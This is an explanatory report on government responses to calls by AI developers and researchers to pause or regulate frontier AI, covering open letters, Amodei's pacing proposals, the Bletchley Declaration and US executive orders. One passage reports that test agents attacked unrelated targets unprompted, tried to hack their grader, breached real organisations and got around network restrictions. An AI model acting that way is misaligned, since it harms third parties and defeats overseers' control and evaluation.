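# How governments have responded to AI developers' calls to pause or regulate advanced AI

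## What developers and researchers asked governments to do

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Only a few companies train such models, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Since March 2023, AI researchers, soon joined by the heads and staff of these companies, have published letters, statements and essays asking for some form of public control over frontier models. These texts differ in what they request and from whom. Some call for a temporary halt to development, some call for officials to acknowledge a danger, and the latest include the outline of a law. A government can grant one of these requests and refuse another, so judging its response requires attention to the exact wording of each.

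### The statements of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, made the first call in an open letter dated 22 March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released the model GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and in a way that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not agree quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. It also called for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks for synthetic content, auditing, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and two senior AI academics, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The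 heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, and the signatories gave no other measure of "more powerful". An official who wanted to enforce the moratorium would first have had to set a threshold.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Yoshua Bengio, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. Two weeks earlier, Altman had told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a licensing agency. The statement had no addressee, measure or deadline, so people who disagreed about remedies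 could all sign it, and a minister could agree with it without taking any action.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published another appeal. The *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build such systems safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. It would not affect existing models. The 2023 letter had asked for a pause of at least six months, but this prohibition has no set length. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, who had signed earlier appeals, signed this one too, along with figures as different as Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Prince Harry. No head of a leading AI company signed.

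The companies were asking for much less at the time. In June 2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and wanted a federal transparency standard instead, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. The standard would have required developers of powerful models to adopt and publish testing policies, but it would not have given anyone the power to stop a model.

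### From transparency to pacing

A year later, Amodei had changed his mind. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that Anthropic had backed transparency laws because nobody could yet say what form the risks would take, and a law written too early might have missed them. He now thought the risks had arrived. His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at cyberattack and defence had, he wrote, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which a frontier model would have to pass tests before release, just as an aircraft must pass technical inspection before it flies. Qualified third parties would test for cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block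 a release only on those four grounds, with protection against political favouritism.

The testing duty would apply above a compute threshold, a device that recurs in almost every AI law and bill. A compute threshold is a cut-off expressed as the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer's machines perform while training a model. A common approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

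where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments it processes in training. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text comes to about 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold at that level, and California's SB 53 has one ten times higher, at 10^26. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because it spares nearly everyone except the largest firms.

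A threshold based on training compute also becomes less useful over time. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that a system's abilities increasingly depend on the software around the model and on the computing power that runs it after training, neither of which such a threshold captures. The paper proposes regulating the large companies themselves, as American law does with banks and insurers. Anthropic's June proposal combines the two approaches. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it covers a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and that either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less and less computing power, so it wants an annual review of the criteria and an eventual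 move to thresholds based on what a model can do. Critics have long accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the regulated firms, for instance by imposing costs that only large firms can bear. The revenue and spending tests would exempt small developers from those costs.

On 28 July 2026, staff at leading AI companies also appealed to the US government, in a letter entitled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but wanted the option to exist in case it became necessary. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, counted 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other leading companies. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki,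 Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google's head of AI safety Anca Dragan. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

By then test agents had already broken into real systems. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents undergoing a test of hacking skill attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes a swarm of agents that, without being asked, attacked targets unrelated to their task and also tried to hack into the "grader" that scored them. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The companies then slowed parts of their own work. OpenAI suspended some training for two weeks in August. In late September, after an agent got around network restrictions during a training run, it announced a wider pause covering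 its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. These pauses were short and the companies chose their terms. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that outside testers told OpenAI they could not determine whether its new model Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway.

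In that essay, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for going further. One was the Hugging Face attack, and the other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. He saw this beginning across the industry. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them. Now he thought an extra year or two would be well spent. He called this "pacing". Unlike in a halt, training would continue, but companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

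Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with employee-like access who check its safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this and asked governments to require it of the others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Competition law is an obstacle because rivals who agree to slow down together may look like a cartel, and NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI* reports that Amodei wanted governments to grant limited exemptions. Third, the United States and other democracies would seek coordination with authoritarian governments while taking the risk of secret cheating into account. Altman publicly agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development.

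### Amodei's five proposals of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned these steps into what Amodei called an early outline of federal legislation, in five parts. He still considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable".

The proposal on risk assessment would extend a duty that some American states already impose. A company would have to assess a frontier model when it began training it, when it began using it internally, and before selling it. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. A duty to assess models only before sale would not have covered the summer's break-ins, which happened during the companies' own testing.

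Amodei proposed that government agencies or licensed private bodies test and audit each frontier model. The government should be able to block commercial releases and also "internal frontier training/deployments" that present an unacceptable risk, he wrote, provided that officials follow a defined administrative process so that they cannot decide arbitrarily or in secret (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). In June he had asked only for a power over deployment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the major companies test before release anyway, and that the hard part is making a bad result carry consequences.

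The proposal on embedded evaluators would require every frontier company to do what Anthropic promised in September. Anthropic says it has begun working with such evaluators, but thezvi finds that the companies have so far given them less than an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Amodei calls the fourth and newest proposal a speed limit. It concerns recursive self-improvement, which he treats as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips or to write code that filters data. At the other, a model would build its successor, and the successor would build the next, without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks no model can do this yet and that no company should attempt it. Under his rule, once a company has a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, it could not use that model to enhance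 the capabilities of future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend substantially. Human researchers would have that time to study the model. As worded, the ban covers only this use. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own 14-day trial of the idea, staff may still use a new model for security and safety research once the company has confirmed that internal use is safe.

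Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, used his group's model of AI development to estimate how much delay the rule would cause. In the model, a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. He also made the generous assumptions that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company that improved its models in small steps might rarely trigger the wait.

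The last proposal would write pacing into law. If a model reached a set level of capability and its developer had not improved safety and security to match, the authorities could block its training or deployment. This overlaps with the blocking power under testing and auditing, but the standard for each level would be set in advance, so a developer would know what it had to show. Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment can support such judgements, and would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

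Amodei wants the federal law to set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force in most areas, rather than override (preempt) them. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through negligence, even when they have complied with the new rules. He asked Congress to pass three bills that would tighten controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Infocom, he argues that a longer American lead gives American companies room to be careful.

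Anthropic took some steps without waiting for a law, including moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Amodei said that no safety incident caused the delay and acknowledged that smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. In Lifland's model, the same delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. The two men are measuring different things, since a company can lose much of its lead through a delay that barely changes when the technology arrives.

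### The OpenAI essay of the same day

Hours later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people, which could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They also proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Their yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability p₁, p₂ and so on to the N words that in fact come next, its perplexity is

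exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N).

A value of 10 means the model's uncertainty was, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. Lower values are better.

Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that the two men did not specify where the first limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Pachocki has conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Altman and Brockman rely on standards that companies share and assign no particular task to governments. The two leading companies both called for limits on the same day, but only Amodei asked for a law.

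### Four kinds of request

The calls contain four kinds of request: a pause, recognition of a risk, regulation, and a government power to halt development. Several calls contain more than one.

| Call | Kind of request | What would grant it |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Pause; regulation | A halt by the laboratories or, failing that, a binding government order; new regulators |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Recognition of a risk | A public declaration, with priority in budgets and diplomacy |
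| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Pause, with conditions in place of an end date | A ban in national law, probably with a treaty |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Regulation; power to block releases | A statute and a body to apply it |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Recognition of a risk; groundwork for a later slowdown | American support for research and diplomacy |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Regulation | A duty to admit evaluators, relief from competition law, talks with China |
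| Amodei, November 2026 | Regulation; power to halt training as well as release | A statute |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | Recognition of a risk; common standards | No specific government act |

A pause stops work now and requires someone to justify restarting it, whereas a power to halt lets work continue until an official intervenes, and a government could hold that power for years without using it. Amodei can therefore reject a pause and, in the same essay, ask for a regulator that can stop a training run. The difference also explains why some of his critics were unmoved. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligence, responded to the November essay by again calling for a ban, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported.

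Regulation differs from both because it assumes that development will continue. A government that passes a testing law has chosen a different policy from a pause, and the companies favour that policy in most of their own texts.

### What a government can do in reply

A speech is the easiest response for a government to give. It can fully meet a request for recognition, requires no legal power and binds nobody, including the government itself.

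A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes to a government without any law to enforce it. Officials can obtain one in weeks. Six AI and chip companies signed one at the White House on 29 September 2026. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* dismissed it as self-regulation under another name. Amodei welcomed it, but he argues that one company breaking its promise is enough to put the public at risk.

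A government can also set up a testing body. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, examines advanced models and gives ministers technical knowledge they would otherwise get from developers. Unless a law gives it powers, such a body can examine only the models that companies agree to show it and cannot stop a release.

A US president can issue an executive order directing federal agencies to use powers they already have. An order takes effect quickly, but the next president can revoke it just as fast. It cannot create a licensing regime for private companies without authority from Congress.

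Only a statute can create lasting duties and penalties of the kind Amodei requested in November, but passing one is slow. Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a US bill needs 60 of 100 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster and, if President Trump vetoes it, 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. AI statutes also don't necessarily address the dangers in these letters. Many governments have binding rules on generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video), but these rules may deal with labelling, fraud or political content and never mention loss of control. A country can therefore have a lot of AI law without having granted any of the requests in the table.

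An international agreement could range from a hotline for reporting incidents to a treaty with inspections. The longer a slowdown has to last, the stronger the agreement needs to be. Amodei hopes for a slowdown of a year or two and puts most of his November effort into domestic law. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks an agreement with Beijing is probably essential.

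## How the 2023 letters reached government agendas

When the pause letter and the extinction statement appeared, ministers already had other reasons to think about AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and several governments were already drafting AI policies. A minister who spoke about AI risk in the summer of 2023 may have been responding to a letter, to ChatGPT, or to a plan officials had been working on for a year. The evidence that a letter influenced policy is strongest where an official named or quoted it and weakest where the policy predated it.

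### The first replies to the pause letter

The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March 2023. The pause letter was dated 22 March but reached the press on the same day as the white paper, when Kahn (2023) reported it in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*. The letter did not prompt the white paper, since the technology minister Paul Scully had told MPs on 20 February that officials were "working at pace" on it, according to UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The white paper proposed no new regulator and left AI to each sector's existing regulators, who were to consider principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, called the government "keenly light touch".

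On 30 March, a member of the House of Lords asked what plans ministers had to seek a six-month pause through the UN Security Council. According to UK Parliament records, the reply on 17 April acknowledged that AI would bring new risks and that regulation would have to adapt, but noted that the letter was "not expressly targeted towards the UK or any other government". Scully made the same point in another written answer to Parliament that day, adding that people had questioned whether some of the signatures were genuine and that some researchers whose work the letter cited had raised concerns. Although the letter named no country, it did call on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop by themselves.

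Also on 17 April, twelve members of the European Parliament who were leading its work on the draft AI Act answered the pause letter with an open letter of their own. They wrote that they shared some of the pause letter's concerns and agreed with its "core message", but disagreed with its "more alarmist statements". They took the core message to be that AI needed "significant political attention", although the pause letter's main request was a pause. Instead of a pause, they promised rules in the AI Act for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Biden to convene a global summit on principles for governing very powerful AI. They asked democratic countries to reflect on systems of oversight and invited other countries to exercise "restraint and responsibility".

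This is the clearest case of the pause letter leading to an official document, since the members named the letter and explained where they disagreed with it. But they wrote that public access to powerful AI and its rapid improvement over the previous year had already made them reconsider their work on the Act. Dragoş Tudorache, one of the two members steering the Act through Parliament, called the demand for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal" that the issue needed political attention, according to Fox News' *EU seeks AI regulation*. The letter probably strengthened the case for rules on foundation models that these members were already inclined to write.

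### Sunak and the laboratory heads

In May a member of the Lords asked for the government's assessment of Geoffrey Hinton's warnings about AI. The minister, Viscount Camrose, replied on 22 May by describing the March white paper, according to UK Parliament records. Two days later, after meeting the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak issued a joint statement with them that used much stronger language, listing risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats" (UK Government, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI*, 2023).

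The extinction statement came out six days after that meeting, so it cannot have been the source of the phrase. The three company heads may have been the source, since they all signed the statement. They had been able to make their case to the Prime Minister in person before making it publicly. They discussed mild measures with him, namely voluntary steps by the laboratories and international cooperation on safety and regulation. The companies also agreed to work with a new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million of initial funding and later grew into Britain's safety institute. Ministers had therefore created and funded the institute's forerunner before the extinction statement came out.

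Sunak replied to the statement on 30 May, the day it appeared. He shared it online and told broadcasters he wanted people who had read about an existential risk to be reassured "that the government is looking very carefully at this", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. The statement plainly prompted his reply, but the activity he pointed to was already under way. He had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan, had met the company heads the week before, and was about to discuss it with Biden in Washington.

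On 7 June, eight days after the statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host the first major summit on AI safety that autumn. The timing suggests that the statement prompted the summit, but there are other possible explanations. The members of the European Parliament had asked for a summit in April, though they wanted the EU and the US to convene it. The G7 had agreed in May that AI safety required international work, and Sunak had been telling broadcasters that Britain could play a "leadership role". The extinction statement may have influenced the summit's theme more than the decision to hold it.

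Sunak was also careful about how far he endorsed the warning. At London Tech Week in June, he appeared alongside Demis Hassabis, one of the signatories. When asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, Sunak first mentioned jobs and misuse, then risks "that some would call existential", according to The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation*. He was also cautious about controls on training. After Sunak gave evidence to a committee of MPs on 4 July, a parliamentary question asked what the government was doing about the reporting and licensing of large training runs. In an answer that UK Parliament dates to 20 July, Scully praised a "proportionate regulatory framework" and said it had to be adaptable, but he did not commit the government to reporting or licensing.

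The choice of Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce is better evidence that the calls for caution had reached the government. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the *Financial Times* in April for slowing the race towards superhuman AI. His job in government was to build a team that could evaluate models, and he had no authority to slow developers down. When he gave evidence to members of the House of Lords that autumn, UK Parliament listed him as chair of the "Frontier AI Taskforce". The body became the AI Safety Institute soon afterwards, and UK Parliament records that the chair of a Lords committee complained to ministers about its "continual name changes".

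### The Security Council meeting of July 2023

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took up the extinction statement within two weeks. On 12 June he told reporters that the alarm over generative AI was loudest among the developers who had designed it, and that they had declared it a threat to humanity on a par with nuclear war. "We must take those warnings seriously," he said in *Secretary-General's opening remarks at press briefing on Policy Brief on Information Integrity* (Guterres, 2023). But he had called the briefing to present proposals on online disinformation and hate speech, and he argued that generative AI must not distract governments from the harm that digital platforms were already doing.

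The Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI on 18 July. Britain, which held the rotating presidency that month, chose the subject. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes the meeting as part of a wider British campaign that also included the March white paper and the planned summit. It adds that Council members had already met on cybersecurity and on technology in peacekeeping in 2021, and on technology and security in 2022. The Council might well have taken up AI without the letters, though perhaps not that summer.

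Guterres told the UN Security Council that the creators of generative AI "themselves have warned" of catastrophic and existential risks, and that failing to act would be a dereliction of duty, according to the record of the Council's *9381st meeting* (2023). Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who had signed the extinction statement, said that both near-term and long-term AI carried a risk of human extinction. But Guterres also cited the growth of ChatGPT, which had reached 100 million users in two months, as a reason for concern.

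Nobody at the meeting proposed a pause. James Cleverly, the British Foreign Secretary, presented four principles for AI (open, responsible, secure and resilient) and invited countries to the autumn summit. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that governments could not leave AI to private companies and should develop ways to test it. Without reliable tests, he argued, companies would know more than the officials regulating them, and regulatory capture would be likely. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, came closest to the language of the March letter when he said that humankind must have "the ability to press the pause button at critical moments", but he did not suggest that such a moment had come. Mozambique's deputy foreign minister supported negotiating a treaty if "credible evidence" of an existential risk emerged.

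Other governments doubted that the Council should discuss the subject. Brazil's representative thought it premature to treat AI mainly as a security matter and preferred the General Assembly, where every member state has a seat. Russia's representative said experts would probably need years to establish the risks, and opposed any supranational body to oversee AI. The American representative described voluntary guidelines and a meeting between Biden and AI companies in May. The members adjourned without adopting any text.

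At the meeting, Guterres backed calls for a new UN body on AI, with the International Atomic Energy Agency as one of the models, and said he was convening an advisory board as a first step. He had mentioned the board at a conference in Geneva on 6 July. When he launched it in October, his remarks in *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity* began with the past year's advances in chatbots, voice cloning and image generators.

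### Von der Leyen and Sunak quote the extinction statement

Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. She proposed a global panel of scientists, technology companies and independent experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, as ANSA (2023) reported. The statement also gave her an argument for the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021 and which she now urged lawmakers to adopt as soon as possible. In the same speech she announced that the EU would open its supercomputers to European AI companies, according to Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative to open up EU high-performance*.

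The six months requested in the pause letter ran out nine days later, and no government had imposed a moratorium. The letter's organisers still considered it a success. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, told the *Guardian* that it had had more impact than he expected. He argued that it had made alarm about AI respectable, and he cited hearings in the US Senate and Sunak's summit as signs of a political awakening. His claim about respectability is plausible, and the twelve members of the European Parliament offer some support for it. The letter's influence on the summit is harder to establish, because Scully had dismissed it in April and Sunak cited the other text when he wanted a warning.

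In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society on 26 October, a week before the summit, Sunak (2023) read out the extinction statement and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's biggest developers warned of such risks. No other British document of 2023 ties policy so directly to either of the 2023 letters. But he also said that the risk was not something people "need to be losing sleep over right now", and that some experts thought it would never materialise. Britain's answer, he said, was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

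Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute to examine and test new models, so that companies would no longer be "marking their own homework". He also proposed an international panel of experts to report on the science, citing the IPCC as von der Leyen had. In the speech, he used the developers' warnings to justify the institute. But the taskforce behind it had been running since the spring, so the warnings explain how he presented the institute, and perhaps its scale, better than they explain why it was created.

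### The Bletchley summit and its Declaration

*U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported on 19 October, before the summit, that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded when 28 countries and the European Union agreed to a joint declaration at Bletchley Park on 1 November. The countries included China and the United States, where Biden had signed an executive order on AI two days earlier. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023) states that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most significant capabilities of frontier models.

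This was much of what the extinction statement had called for. Governments with very different politics acknowledged in writing that the most advanced AI could do catastrophic damage, and mentioned loss of control as well as misuse. They called action urgent, but did not use the words "extinction" or "existential" or rank the danger alongside pandemics or nuclear war.

The Declaration meets none of the pause letter's main demands. It does not require any government to pass a law, any company to submit a model for testing, or anyone to stop or delay training. The signatories "resolve" to work together and "encourage" developers to be transparent about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. Each country may classify risks according to its own circumstances, and all should consider a "pro-innovation" approach. The text defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most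 advanced models of the day, with no compute threshold or other measure that an official could apply. The only date in its plans is 2024, when the signatories hoped to meet again.

On the second day, a smaller group went further and supported cooperation on testing. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as supporters, but not China. The arrangement was voluntary. The new institute had no legal power to demand a model and depended on this arrangement. Sunak had presented this as an advantage in October, saying that the companies already trusted Britain with "privileged access".

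The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) called the Declaration a "landmark agreement". The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged that Sunak could be satisfied with how the summit went, but that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's wish to lead. In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee complained that the government had moved too far towards a high-stakes view of AI safety since April 2023, in the months after the pause letter. The committee was less sure that this shift had produced new policy, because ministers had conceived many of their research and commercial initiatives before it.

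The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told the Commons on 9 November that the summit was "a turning point in our history" and went straight on to the growth of Britain's AI industry, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023). Labour's shadow minister, Matt Rodda, pressed her to regulate frontier AI. She replied that a law would have taken about a year, and that "we don't have a year to wait" because the next models would arrive within six months, as LBC's *Government not rushing into new AI laws, says Science Secretary* reported. The pause letter had warned of the same gap between the pace of development and regulation, and had called for delaying the models to close it. Donelan instead accepted the developers' timetable and relied on voluntary testing to keep up with it.

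## What American presidents did without Congress

Congress had passed no law on frontier models by early December 2026, so the federal response came from presidents and the agencies under them. A president can ask executives for promises without legal authority, but needs a law to give a company orders. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power.

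Presidents Biden and Trump relied on statutes that Congress had written for other purposes. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for keeping the military supplied. Trump's Commerce Department used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which governs the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Agencies that enforce general business law, chiefly the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can also investigate AI companies as they would any other company.

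### The commitments of July 2023

On 4 May 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google's parent Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI at the White House. Officials and companies then agreed on eight voluntary commitments, which Biden announced on 21 July. The first signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined the following summer, bringing the total to sixteen. Because the White House could not impose terms, the commitments included only what the companies would accept, and the leading companies were already doing much of it.

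The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models before release, particularly to see whether the models could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They also promised to share information about dangers with governments and each other, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and guard the weights of unreleased models, which are the parameters a thief could use to run them. Other commitments were to develop ways of marking AI-generated sound and images, publish each major model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI for problems such as cancer and climate change.

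Commitments about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything on the market in July 2023. The text set no deadlines and no standard for how much testing was enough. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Congress has passed no such law, so the commitments nominally remain in effect.

Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, measured how well the sixteen companies had kept their eight commitments. They scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero.

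A company could score zero on this rubric and still guard its weights well, because it might publish nothing about its security, perhaps for good reason. But nobody outside the company could tell, and the 2023 text gave no official the right to inspect its security.

### Biden's reporting order

Biden went beyond promises on 30 October 2023, when he signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act. That Act lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence, and it makes wilful refusal a crime. The order told the Commerce Department to use this power on anyone training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

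A developer above the threshold had to report its training plans, how it protected the training process, who held the model's weights and how it guarded them, and the results of its safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report too, if the machines could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster would reach the model threshold in

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds,

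or about twelve days. Real machines run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is more realistic. The two rules together would have told officials who was training a very large model and who had the equipment to train one soon.

The order did not require anyone to pass a test, so a company could report alarming results and release the model the next day without breaking any rule. Most of the order's other instructions were to federal agencies, and *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, classes it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

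In January 2024 the White House said that Commerce had begun to compel reports. That September the department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025. He revoked the order that day, which ended the instruction to collect reports, and the quarterly rule never took effect. The voluntary commitments were separate from the order, so the revocation did not affect them. The government's new testing institute also survived.

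### Trump's frontier order

Trump's first AI orders aimed to remove obstacles for developers, and Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, targeted state AI laws. By spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview had shown what a model could do in a cyberattack, some of his officials were talking publicly about an "FDA for AI", named after the agency that approves new drugs. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes how the White House invited executives to the Oval Office in late May to watch Trump sign an order on frontier models, then abruptly cancelled. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had lobbied against the order overnight.

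Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June. It lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days, down from 90 in the May draft. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", early users whom developers and officials choose together. The section on frontier models states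 that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence or approval for new models.

Biden's order required developers to report information about models above a published threshold. Trump's order lets officials examine the model itself, but only if the developer agrees, and its threshold is secret. Its tests also cover only cyber capability, one of the four dangers in Amodei's June essay. Amodei wrote there that the order should make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order "does almost nothing to protect Americans", Lennett reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought instead that the order was not really voluntary, and that officials would use its open-ended terms to gain control over how companies develop AI.

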